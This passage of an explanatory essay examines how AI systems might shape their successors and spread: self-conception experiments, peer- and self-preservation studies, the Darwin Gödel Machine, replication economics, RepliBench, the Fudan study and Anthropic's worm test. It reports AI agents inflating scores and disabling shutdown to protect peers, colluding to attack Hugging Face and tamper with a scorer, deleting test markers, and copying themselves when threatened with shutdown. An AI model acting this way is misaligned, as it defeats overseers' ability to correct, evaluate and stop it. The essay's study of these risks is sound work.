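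A model could also influence its successor more directly if developers let it choose its successor's training data. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some copies learned that they were their weights, and others that they were the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues did not cover what a model should want or do.

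The researchers then asked each copy to prepare a training pool for its successor. The pool had six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different self-conception, and the copy could leave them equal or increase one group to half the pool. The copies increased the group that matched their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of responses.

In another scenario, models chose whether their successor would follow the human operator, continue the current model or take orders from it. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Copies that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator only 41% to 46% of the time, and in most other cases chose to have the successor continue the current model. Copies that identified with their weights or the running process, which a successor couldn't carry on, chose the operator about 85% of the time.

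These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model had access to a real training run. The original models' answers are also reassuring. But a developer who trained a model to describe itself as part of a family might not expect this to affect whom its successor obeys.

### Which version people release

AI systems have the least authority over which models are released. Companies make that decision, and AI systems mostly supply evidence for it. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR's staff drew the conclusions, and OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

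This works less well if the reviewer protects the model under review. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model had to grade another agent's work and had information that a low score would lead to the agent's shutdown. The researchers had designed the work to deserve a failing score. Without being told to, all eight models protected the other agent in at least some scenarios, for example by inflating its score or disabling the shutdown setting. They did so more often if the agent had been cooperative in the past, at rates of up to 99%.

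A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models and found the same pattern in most scenarios, though the rates sometimes differed from the original results, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as the AI, so the behaviour looks more like misplaced leniency than solidarity among machines. That leniency could still affect selection, since a system that got along well with its graders would be more likely to survive.

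Models may also influence decisions about their own replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave 23 models the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model considered 1,000 such cases twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the candidate. In 3.5% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued for keeping the installed system when playing that role and for replacing it when playing the candidate. A version of Grok 4 Fast did so in 77.7% of cases, and 13 of the 23 models did so in more than 40%.

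The same weights produced arguments for both sides, much as a debater argues an assigned position, so this is not good evidence of a survival drive. A bias of this kind would help whichever system was already installed rather than any particular lineage.

A smaller test with real model names comes closer to showing a preference for a lineage. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although both had better scores than its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly every replacement, including some with worse scores than its own. Its low rate in the main test may therefore reflect deference more than good judgement.

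Hao and Ho found that training could make models strongly prefer being replaced by an identical deployment rather than an unrelated system. The original models approved their own shutdown 47% of the time if an identical deployment would take over and 58% of the time if an unrelated system would. After training, copies that identified with their weights approved it 74% of the time for an identical deployment and 18% of the time for an unrelated system.

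A release decision also depends on honest test results. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the 2026 OpenAI evaluation of about 1,200 agents that Lo and Zhao cite. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week in July. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in separate environments, but they used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents ended their own attempts early to gather information about the scorer for the others.

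The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts, so people could still find out what had happened. The reasons Greenblatt lists also don't include a wish to be copied or released. But choosing between models by those scores could have favoured the ones that were best at cheating.

### How a small preference adds up

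A slight preference for one's own type can change a population even if both types do equally good work. Suppose a population of AI systems consists of types A and B, and in each round every system chooses one system to copy. It chooses at random, except that it gives its own type 1.1 times the normal weight, so a system choosing between one A and one B would pick its own type 52.4% of the time.

If p is A's share of the population, the chance that each type chooses an A is:

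A chooses A: 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p)

B chooses A: p / (p + 1.1(1 − p))

When A's share is 60%, these chances are 62.3% and 57.7%. Since 60% of the choosers are A and 40% are B, A's share in the next round is 0.6 × 62.3% + 0.4 × 57.7%, or about 60.4%. The more common type gains because more choosers prefer it. At 50%, the two preferences cancel out and the shares stay the same. If nothing else changed, A would reach 65% after 10 rounds and pass 90% after 42. Any hidden disposition that A's members happened to share would spread with it.

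B can overcome this bias by doing better work, but it needs a larger lead as it becomes rarer. The last column of the table shows how much extra weight every chooser would have to give B for its quality just to stop A from growing.

| A's share now | A's share after one round | Quality lead B needs to hold its share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 60% | 60.4% | about 2% |
| 90% | 90.7% | about 8% |

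A type that does most of the choosing can benefit even if it isn't common. If A made up half of the candidates but 60% of the judges, its share would rise from 50% to about 50.5% in one round. For this reason, the popularity of OpenAI's models as medical judges makes their self-preference more of a concern.

People can remove most of this advantage as long as they still choose the judges. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different families. In the example, if A and B each made half of the decisions regardless of their numbers, a type with a 60% share would stay at almost exactly 60%.

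## When AI systems design their own successors

An AI system that designs its successor has more influence over the next generation than one that only chooses among candidates. Animals can't design their offspring. Mutations in DNA are random and most do harm, so a species depends on selection to keep the few useful ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that an AI capable of evolving wouldn't have to wait for useful mutations, because it could improve itself by design.

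According to the Price equation, if every copy has the same fitness as its parent, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result that goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher. In the earlier example of two equally common lineages with fitness 1.1 and 1.3, the variance is 0.01, so mean fitness rises from 1.2 by about 0.008. If the systems also design successors that are on average 0.05 fitter than themselves, mean fitness rises by about 0.058, and most of the increase comes from design. If their successors are instead 0.05 less fit, mean fitness falls, even though selection still favours the fitter lineage.

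### Harris's model

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this process as a tree that never stops growing. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. There are so many possible programs (the number that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits) that Harris assumes no lineage ever returns to an earlier design.

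People can't choose what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness. Suppose a program has a fitness of 1.5 and designs successor X 80% of the time and successor Y 20% of the time. Then 100 units of the program become 150 units in the next generation, 120 of X and 30 of Y. X and Y have their own fitness values and design their own successors. The mathematics doesn't depend on what determines the fitness values, so it would also apply to lineages that paid for their own computing power.

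Harris calls a trait heritable if programs that have it design only successors that have it too. A value would meet this definition only if systems built it into their successors every time. Hao and Ho's models usually, but not always, favoured training data that taught their own self-conception, so that self-conception would not count as heritable.

### The lineage exponent

Harris's main tool is the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of a lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent g is:

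g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

A lineage's exponent can also be calculated from fitness, as the geometric mean over all generations of its members' ordinary average fitness in each generation. For example, if half of every generation has a fitness of 2.0 and the other half 0.5, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. If instead all its members have a fitness of 2.0 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, the lineage doubles and then halves, so its exponent is 1. Some lineages have no single exponent because their growth swings over longer and longer periods, and for these Harris uses an upper and a lower value.

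Suppose lineages A and B both start with 100 units. Lineage A starts with a fitness of 1.5 but designs successors with a fitness of 1.2. Lineage B starts with a fitness of 1.0 but designs successors with a fitness of 1.3. Later generations keep their lineage's new fitness.

| Generations | Size of A | Size of B | B's share | A's average growth | B's average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 40% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
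| 7 | 448 | 483 | 52% | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 4,792 | 14,619 | 75% | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.1 million | 38 million | 97% | 1.21 | 1.29 |

The last two columns approach the exponents, 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B. A's good start gives it a one-time lead, making it 1.5 times as large as B. B then gains about 8% on A in every generation and overtakes it in the seventh. Harris proves that in such a contest, the share of the lineage with the higher exponent always approaches 100%.

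A lineage exponent can fall from parent to successor but never rise, because a program's lineage already includes everything its successors will produce. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5. The next step up or down is 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The first program's exponent is 2, but the successor at 0.5 has an exponent of only 1, because its descendants' fitness can't exceed 1 even if every later step is up. Every lineage that takes a step down eventually dwindles to a negligible share of the population.

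These results concern the very long run, and a developer might not wait that long. Anyone who kept only the larger lineage after five generations would have dropped B. Harris also treats populations as quantities that can shrink indefinitely without disappearing. A real lineage with three running copies could easily die out before its better successors arrived.

### When fitness rises and when people benefit

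Fitness need not increase in Harris's model. If each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero. A capable system presumably wouldn't do this on purpose, but it may be good at a job without being good at designing another system to do it.

If every program has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, this sets a minimum for long-run growth, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever. Harris gets a stronger result from *locked copies*, which have the same fitness as the original and only ever copy themselves. If every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and there is an upper limit on how fit programs can be, mean fitness converges to that limit. Once a lineage finds a good design, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate, however badly its other successors turn out. Locked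 copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so almost none of the systems still running design anything new.

Software is easy to copy exactly, but it is less realistic to assume that a copy's fitness stays constant. A model that customers loved in 2024 would attract few of them in 2026, even with the same weights. The upper limit on fitness also matters. Without it, a lineage could repeatedly make breakthroughs so large that its successors outnumbered all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors could be failures.

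High fitness helps people only if fitter systems are also more beneficial. Harris shows that with locked copies and limited fitness, the expected benefit to people settles at the average benefit of systems with the highest reachable fitness, provided that average benefit changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. For example, suppose average benefit rises to 10 at a fitness of 1.5, then falls to 3 at the maximum fitness of 2.0 because the last gains in fitness come from keeping users hooked. Expected benefit would then settle at 3. If a single bad system could do unlimited damage, expected benefit might not settle at all, even if such systems became extremely rare.

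Harris also considers systems whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. With locked copies and limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.3, a fully capable, honest lineage stays at 1.0 and loses to one that reaches 1.3 by maximizing both. A deception bonus of 0.01 would eventually have the same effect, but much more slowly.

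This result depends on deception and capability being independent, so that a system loses no capability by deceiving. If deception used computing time that the system needed for its work, the fittest system might be only slightly deceptive or even honest. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code from different lineages, and developers' responses when they catch a system deceiving them.

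### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have already built small systems that redesign themselves. The idea goes back to *Goedel Machines* (2003), in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was useful. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

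Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, it selects parent agents from an archive. Another model reads a record of each parent's work on test problems and suggests one improvement, and the parent then edits its own code to make the change. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, and about half of the new agents could. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so only the code around it evolves.

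An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of test problems the agent solved, and n is the number of working successors it already has. An agent that solved 50% of the problems and has four successors gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so it is more likely to be chosen despite its lower score. The test problems came from the benchmarks SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

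After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of that benchmark's problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but the comparisons between selection rules are still informative. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, the best agent reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. The successful lineage had twice produced an agent that scored worse than its parent, but a later agent outperformed them all. Without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest working version, and the score reached just 23%. Like Harris's locked copies, the archive prevents a bad successor from erasing a good design.

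In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench problems and 0.383 on Polyglot. Estimating each agent's potential from the combined results of its whole lineage raised the correlations to 0.778 and 0.626. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlations were much closer, at 0.406 using the agent's own score and 0.512 using its lineage's results.

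Choosing parents by their lineage's results also produced slightly better agents. The best one solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench problems, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions, a difference of two problems. The method also took less than half the computing time. The experiment supports Harris's general point but doesn't test his theorem, because Wang and colleagues were looking for the best single descendant, while Harris's exponent measures the growth of a whole lineage.

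### Breeding or open evolution

In their paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as one of several techniques that are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, where selection happens without human control. Boudry disagrees and considers it still breeding, because people chose the benchmarks and an agent's score on them largely determines whether it reproduces. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues don't mention the machine and argue instead that breeding can go wrong too.

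The machine's design mostly supports Boudry's view. Agents can't edit the rule that selects parents, and they run in isolated environments with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a truly open-ended process wouldn't tie improvement to a single objective, and that the tasks could evolve along with the agents.

But people did give up some control. Nobody approved the individual changes, and people influenced them mainly through the instructions they had written at the start. Some systems go further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

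An agent that rewrites its method for making changes still doesn't decide how many successors it gets. It would have more control over that if it could edit the rule for selecting parents, which Zhang and colleagues propose as future work. The agent could then raise its lineage's chances of being selected without solving more problems. People would still be paying for the computers, though, and could stop the run.

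### Objective tasks instead of human judgment

Harris tentatively suggests basing reproduction on automatically scored tasks rather than human judgment. If nobody's opinion affects how many successors a system gets, fooling people no longer helps it spread. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking).

This happened in another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to fix this. They scored agents automatically, using special markers that the agent's code wrote into a log whenever it used a tool. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the markers that the test relied on, despite instructions not to change them, and got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. The researchers had hidden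 the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code wasn't hidden.

The second agent had no human judge to deceive, so the result is consistent with Harris's prediction. Still, the agent left a log that would have misled anyone who trusted it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also mostly trying to beat an automatic scorer. Objective scoring works better when the result is hard to fake, as with a mathematical proof that a separate program checks.

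Developers also have a commercial reason to improve their tests. Self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), the point where they level off depends partly on how well people measure improvement.

A larger problem is that selecting systems only by their coding scores would remove human judgment, which also selects against bad behaviour. Boudry's case for domestication relies on companies noticing deception and retraining the systems responsible. With coding scores alone, an honest system and a dishonest one that coded equally well would leave the same number of successors. Developers could add a test for honesty, but a system might then gain by passing it dishonestly.

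As a compromise, task scores could decide how many successors a system gets, and people could only reject systems that seem dangerous. Deception would still help a system that deserved rejection. But a system that would pass an honest inspection would not get more successors by looking even better, whereas it would if people's ratings set the number.

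## How an AI system could obtain resources and copy itself

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, but Zhang and colleagues paid for the computers and wrote the rule for how many successors each agent got. An agent could decide its own number of successors only if it could get more computers without anyone's approval. It might rent them with money it had earned or break into other people's machines.

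### The four stages of the loop

Autonomous copying is a loop with four stages: income, computing power, a working copy and continued running. An agent first earns money, pays for the computers it already uses and saves what is left. When it has saved enough, it rents another computer, sets up its weights, instructions and memory files there, and gets the copy running. Both agents must then keep running long enough to repeat the process.

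*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes this loop for agents that hold their money in a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent has to earn enough to cover its computing, storage and transaction fees, and it needs reserves for weeks when its revenue falls short. Once its savings exceed a "replication budget", it can rent more computing power and launch a copy, which may have its own wallet and keep all its earnings. The paper argues that all the parts of such an agent already exist, although nobody has shown that they work together for long.

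The loop breaks if the copy can't make further copies. For this reason, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a new AI system as a member of a population only once it can help add more members. Renting a server or moving a file of weights isn't enough. Recruiting an agent that is already running does count, and the paper gives the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as an example. But recruitment may contribute little to natural selection, because a recruit with different weights doesn't inherit the recruiter's traits.

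An agent that breaks into computers doesn't need to earn money to run, since the owners pay for the electricity. An agent that works inside an AI company might not need to either. Discussing METR's May 2026 report on unauthorised deployments inside these companies, Robert Wiblin says the likely motive comes from training that rewards models for solving problems aggressively.

### The break-even condition

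Suppose an agent earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run, so it saves $2 a day. If it runs for 60 days on average before somebody shuts it down, it saves $120 over its life. A new copy costs $100, including the money it needs to get started. The agent can therefore pay for 1.2 copies on average. This is its *reproduction number*, R:

R = (daily income − daily running cost) × expected days before shutdown / cost of a new copy

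If R is above 1, each agent more than replaces itself and the population grows. If the same agent lasted only 40 days on average, it would save $80 and R would be 0.8, so the population would shrink even though every agent made a profit. The population would hold steady if agents lasted 50 days on average, the time it takes to save $100.

The table shows how R responds to one change at a time, using the same invented figures.

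| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Expected life falls from 60 days to 40 | 0.80 |
| Daily income falls from $12 to $11 | 0.60 |
| Daily running cost falls from $10 to $9 | 1.80 |
| Cost of a copy falls from $100 to $50 | 2.40 |
| One copying attempt in five fails and wastes the money | 0.96 |

Doubling the profit, doubling the expected life and halving the cost of a copy all have the same effect on R. Skill at copying mainly lowers the cost of each successful copy, so it can't make up for a lack of profit. An agent that copied itself perfectly every time but earned only $10 a day would have an R of zero. When income is close to costs, even a small fall in income greatly reduces profit. In the example, an 8% fall in income halves R.

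The formula assumes that agents never lose their savings. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 60 chance of shutdown every day, and any unspent money disappears with it. The average life is still 60 days, but an agent has only a 43% chance of lasting the 50 days it needs to save for its first copy. It would make about 0.76 copies on average rather than 1.2, and would need an expected life of about 73 days to average one copy. Agents that pooled their money would avoid most of this loss.

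A population with an R above 1 can still grow slowly. If 100 of these agents pooled their savings, they would set aside $200 a day, enough for two new copies, and would lose about 1.67 agents a day to shutdowns. The population would grow by about 0.33% a day and take nearly seven months to double.

If an agent steals its computing power, the formula no longer needs to include income and running costs. R is the number of machines that each copy takes over before somebody removes that copy.

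### Whether agents can earn a living

Most of the evidence on income comes from simulated shops. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a language model runs a vending machine. Its score is its final net worth, which includes cash, any money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but even the top models had runs in which they failed to sell a single item. This inconsistency would be a serious problem for an agent that paid for its own computers, because one bad run could bankrupt it and shut it down.

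Later simulations are longer and more complicated. *AhaBench* (2026) includes a vending business that runs for a simulated year but closes early if it loses $500 or goes 20 days without a successful order. The agent bases each decision on the current state of the business and short summaries of up to eight recent steps. The benchmark measures survival separately from profit, which is useful because R depends on both. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent supplies 20 different sites from a shared warehouse and pays for every visit. *AutoVend* also lists simulations of online stores and a supermarket, and a version of *Vending-Bench* in which several agents compete.

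Agents have also run real shops. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude manage a small automated store in its office for about a month. However, an agent that runs a shop for its owner can use the owner's premises, bank account and legal identity. An autonomous agent would have to find substitutes for these, and its customers might leave if they found out that nobody was responsible for it.

The most complete test of the financial side of the loop used no language model. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), Dogariu and Pouwelse describe a program that shares freely licensed videos, holds Bitcoin and rents the server it runs on. Every twelve hours, it applies fixed rules. If its lease is running low, it buys more time. If it can afford to launch a copy and still have enough for about three months of rent, it launches one and gives it 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. If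 it has less than two days left on its lease and can't pay for more, it sends its money to the richest other copy it can find. This last rule reduces the loss of savings described above, though it wouldn't help after a sudden shutdown.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. With a grant of €10,000 and no income, it multiplied for months, reaching 33 copies, then ran out of money on day 153. A growing population is therefore poor evidence that agents can support themselves, since they may just be spending their initial funds.

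In a second test, the copies received a simulated income, and the population stayed between 40 and 80 for most of 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Each copy inherited its parent's level of caution with a slight change, and this level set how much rent money it had to keep in reserve. The less cautious lineages spread because they reproduced faster when income was high, and the cautious ones didn't show the expected advantage when income stopped.

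This shows that a program with an income doesn't need much intelligence to manage its own reproduction. The researchers chose how much money came in, so this doesn't show that the program could earn an income itself. People could also intervene easily, because every copy checked for new code once a minute and installed whatever it found, so one update could change the whole population.

### RepliBench and the Fudan study

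*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether language models can do the technical work of copying themselves. It divides the problem into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks grouped into 20 families.

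The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 families. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other companies run on new customers, and to build copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

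Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of meeting it. An agent in the real world might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could cost money or alert somebody. It would also have to complete every stage in sequence. If it had a 90% chance of getting through each of four stages, it would complete all four only 66% of the time.

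RepliBench tested models that are now old, so its results are better evidence of which steps were hard than of what current systems can do. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to run reliably for long periods. Both weaknesses affect R directly, because an agent that can't pass an identity check may have to pay more for computers or do without them, and an unreliable copy has a shorter expected life.

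Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested the copying stage from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They connected 32 language models to a program that let the models run commands on a computer, then told each system to replicate itself but not how to do it. A trial counted as a success only if a separate copy was running at the end and answered messages. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once.

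Larger models succeeded more often. A model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, succeeded in 10% of trials, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. All the successful models had scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability. Pan and colleagues also set up situations where a system, while working on something else, learned that people planned to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself without being explicitly told to.

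OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues point out that many public rankings placed those models above the ones that succeeded at Fudan. But the tests weren't equally hard. At Fudan, the target was a virtual machine on the same physical server, the system had a way to access it, and the researchers had already installed basic software. No system had to earn money, rent anything or stay hidden. The study measured how often a copying attempt works, which is only part of the formula. R also depends on income, so an agent with a 70% success rate and no income still has an R of zero.

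The Fudan researchers mostly used models whose weights are public, because only an agent that has its model's weights could make a fully independent copy of itself. Many agents instead send their requests to a model on a company's servers. If such an agent copied its instructions and notes to another computer, both the original and the copy would stop working when the company cut off access.

By 2026, researchers were testing agents that spread by breaking into computers. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that agents copied models from one machine to another, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80% of the time in some scenarios. Antoine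 Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, described the result to Live Science as "more a worm with a planner attached". A *worm* is a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, without anyone installing it. The description seems fair, but a worm that can plan is still new, because ordinary worms tend to fail on machines their creators didn't prepare for.

### Anthropic's October 2026 experiments

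The largest AI models need data centres, where their owners can monitor them and switch them off, but smaller models can run almost anywhere. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers first tested whether such devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply, or a few short paragraphs, would take about 13 minutes. People set up this network, so the test showed only that the hardware was sufficient.

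In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Getting software to work on an unfamiliar machine often takes people hours, and it is the step where an AI worm would have the clearest advantage over an ordinary worm.

Notes from earlier attempts raised a small model's success rate at this step from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin described, and it happened without any change to the model's weights. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help because the small model couldn't produce useful questions.

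The main experiment combined the steps. The researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working language model on each. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was the only open-weight model that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

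The researchers simplified this test in two ways. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the devices had an open connection that required no login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it directed the worm from a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them.

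The second simplification matters more for evolution. Under the Fudan definition, a copy must be able to do everything the original can, but here the model that did the copying never copied its own weights. Switching off the separate server would have stopped the whole worm. If GLM-5.2 had some unusual disposition, the Llama models on the devices wouldn't have inherited it through their weights. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's acknowledgment that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

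A network of eight machines is also too small to measure R. Even if the worm infects every machine, it makes only seven new copies, or 0.875 per machine, because it then has no machines left to infect.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software launched the worm, that they had told it to spread and that they had left the target machines open. He is right that the test doesn't show whether a model would try to copy itself on its own initiative, but it is still some evidence of ability, and a criminal could give a model the same instructions.

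Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. That would remove the need for a separate server only if the devices could run such a model well. Saxton's small home test suggests that the limits are tight. The largest model that fitted comfortably on the cheap computer that controls Saxton's lights had 1 billion parameters. It passed six of eight simple checks, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A model with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the computer could spare. Splitting a larger model across many devices avoids the memory problem but makes the model very slow.

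Even a huge worm of this kind might have little computing power. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers estimate that a network of 2 million hijacked devices, about the peak size of the real network Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies at 15 devices per copy. The combined output of those copies would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. If the number of devices doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would need about two months to reach 2 million. The worm would also be fairly easy to notice, because each new copy would require sending several gigabytes of data to a device that normally uses much less.

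### When agents work together

The formula for R treats each agent's chances as independent of how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka show how this could go wrong if agents work together. In their basic model, agents try to add new members on their own, and the population grows only if

chance of success × members added per success > share of members lost

where everything refers to the same period of time. If each success adds one member and the population loses 10% of its members per period, an agent needs a success rate above 10%. The size of the population makes no difference, since ten times as many agents gain and lose ten times as many members.

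In their second model, the whole group works on a single attempt, and success lets every member add more. They treat each attempt as a search through possible actions, in which larger groups can search further but with diminishing returns. If N agents work together, the chance of success is then roughly

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × N^(−a)

where p(1) is the chance for a single agent and a measures how much extra members help. Suppose one agent succeeds 2% of the time and a is only 0.02. Members last for ten attempts on average, and each success lets every member add one more, so R is ten times the chance of success.

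| Agents working together | Chance of success | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| 71 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 14.6% | 1.46 |

A group of fewer than 71 agents would die out and a larger one would grow, even though the agents are identical. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups. If AI agents behaved this way, a developer who found that ten of them couldn't sustain themselves would learn little about whether a thousand could.

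Some of the model's assumptions favour large groups, namely that there are always more computers to take over and that members of a large group are no more likely to be caught than members of a small one. If a group of 1,000 attracted enough attention to halve its members' expected lives, R would fall from 1.46 to 0.73. Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a starting point for experiments rather than a forecast, and nobody has yet measured how much extra agents help with this kind of task.

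### How large a population could become

In 2024, METR examined how far a population of rogue agents might grow and saw no decisive barrier to its reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. METR was judging what capable agents could eventually do, before most of the tests described here existed. Since then, models have gone from completing separate steps to completing a simplified version of the copying stage. The evidence about income has changed much less, because no published test shows an agent earning enough to cover its own costs for months without a human owner.

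To gain real influence, agents in hiding would have to avoid the people trying to shut them down and keep up with models that companies improve using far more computing power. The estimate for the 2 million hijacked devices suggests how difficult that could be. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, openly and on much better hardware. A small population of weak agents might survive for years without much influence, as some computer viruses have. Natural selection would still act on these agents as long as they kept copying themselves with some variation.

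### Copying with human help comes first

Black and colleagues wrote that models might soon be able to replicate if they improved in their weak areas "or with human assistance". Human assistance is the easier route, because a person needs to do only what the agent can't, such as opening a bank account, passing an identity check or providing the first $100. Users already help chatbot personas to spread by sharing the text that recreates them, which requires no technical skill from the model.

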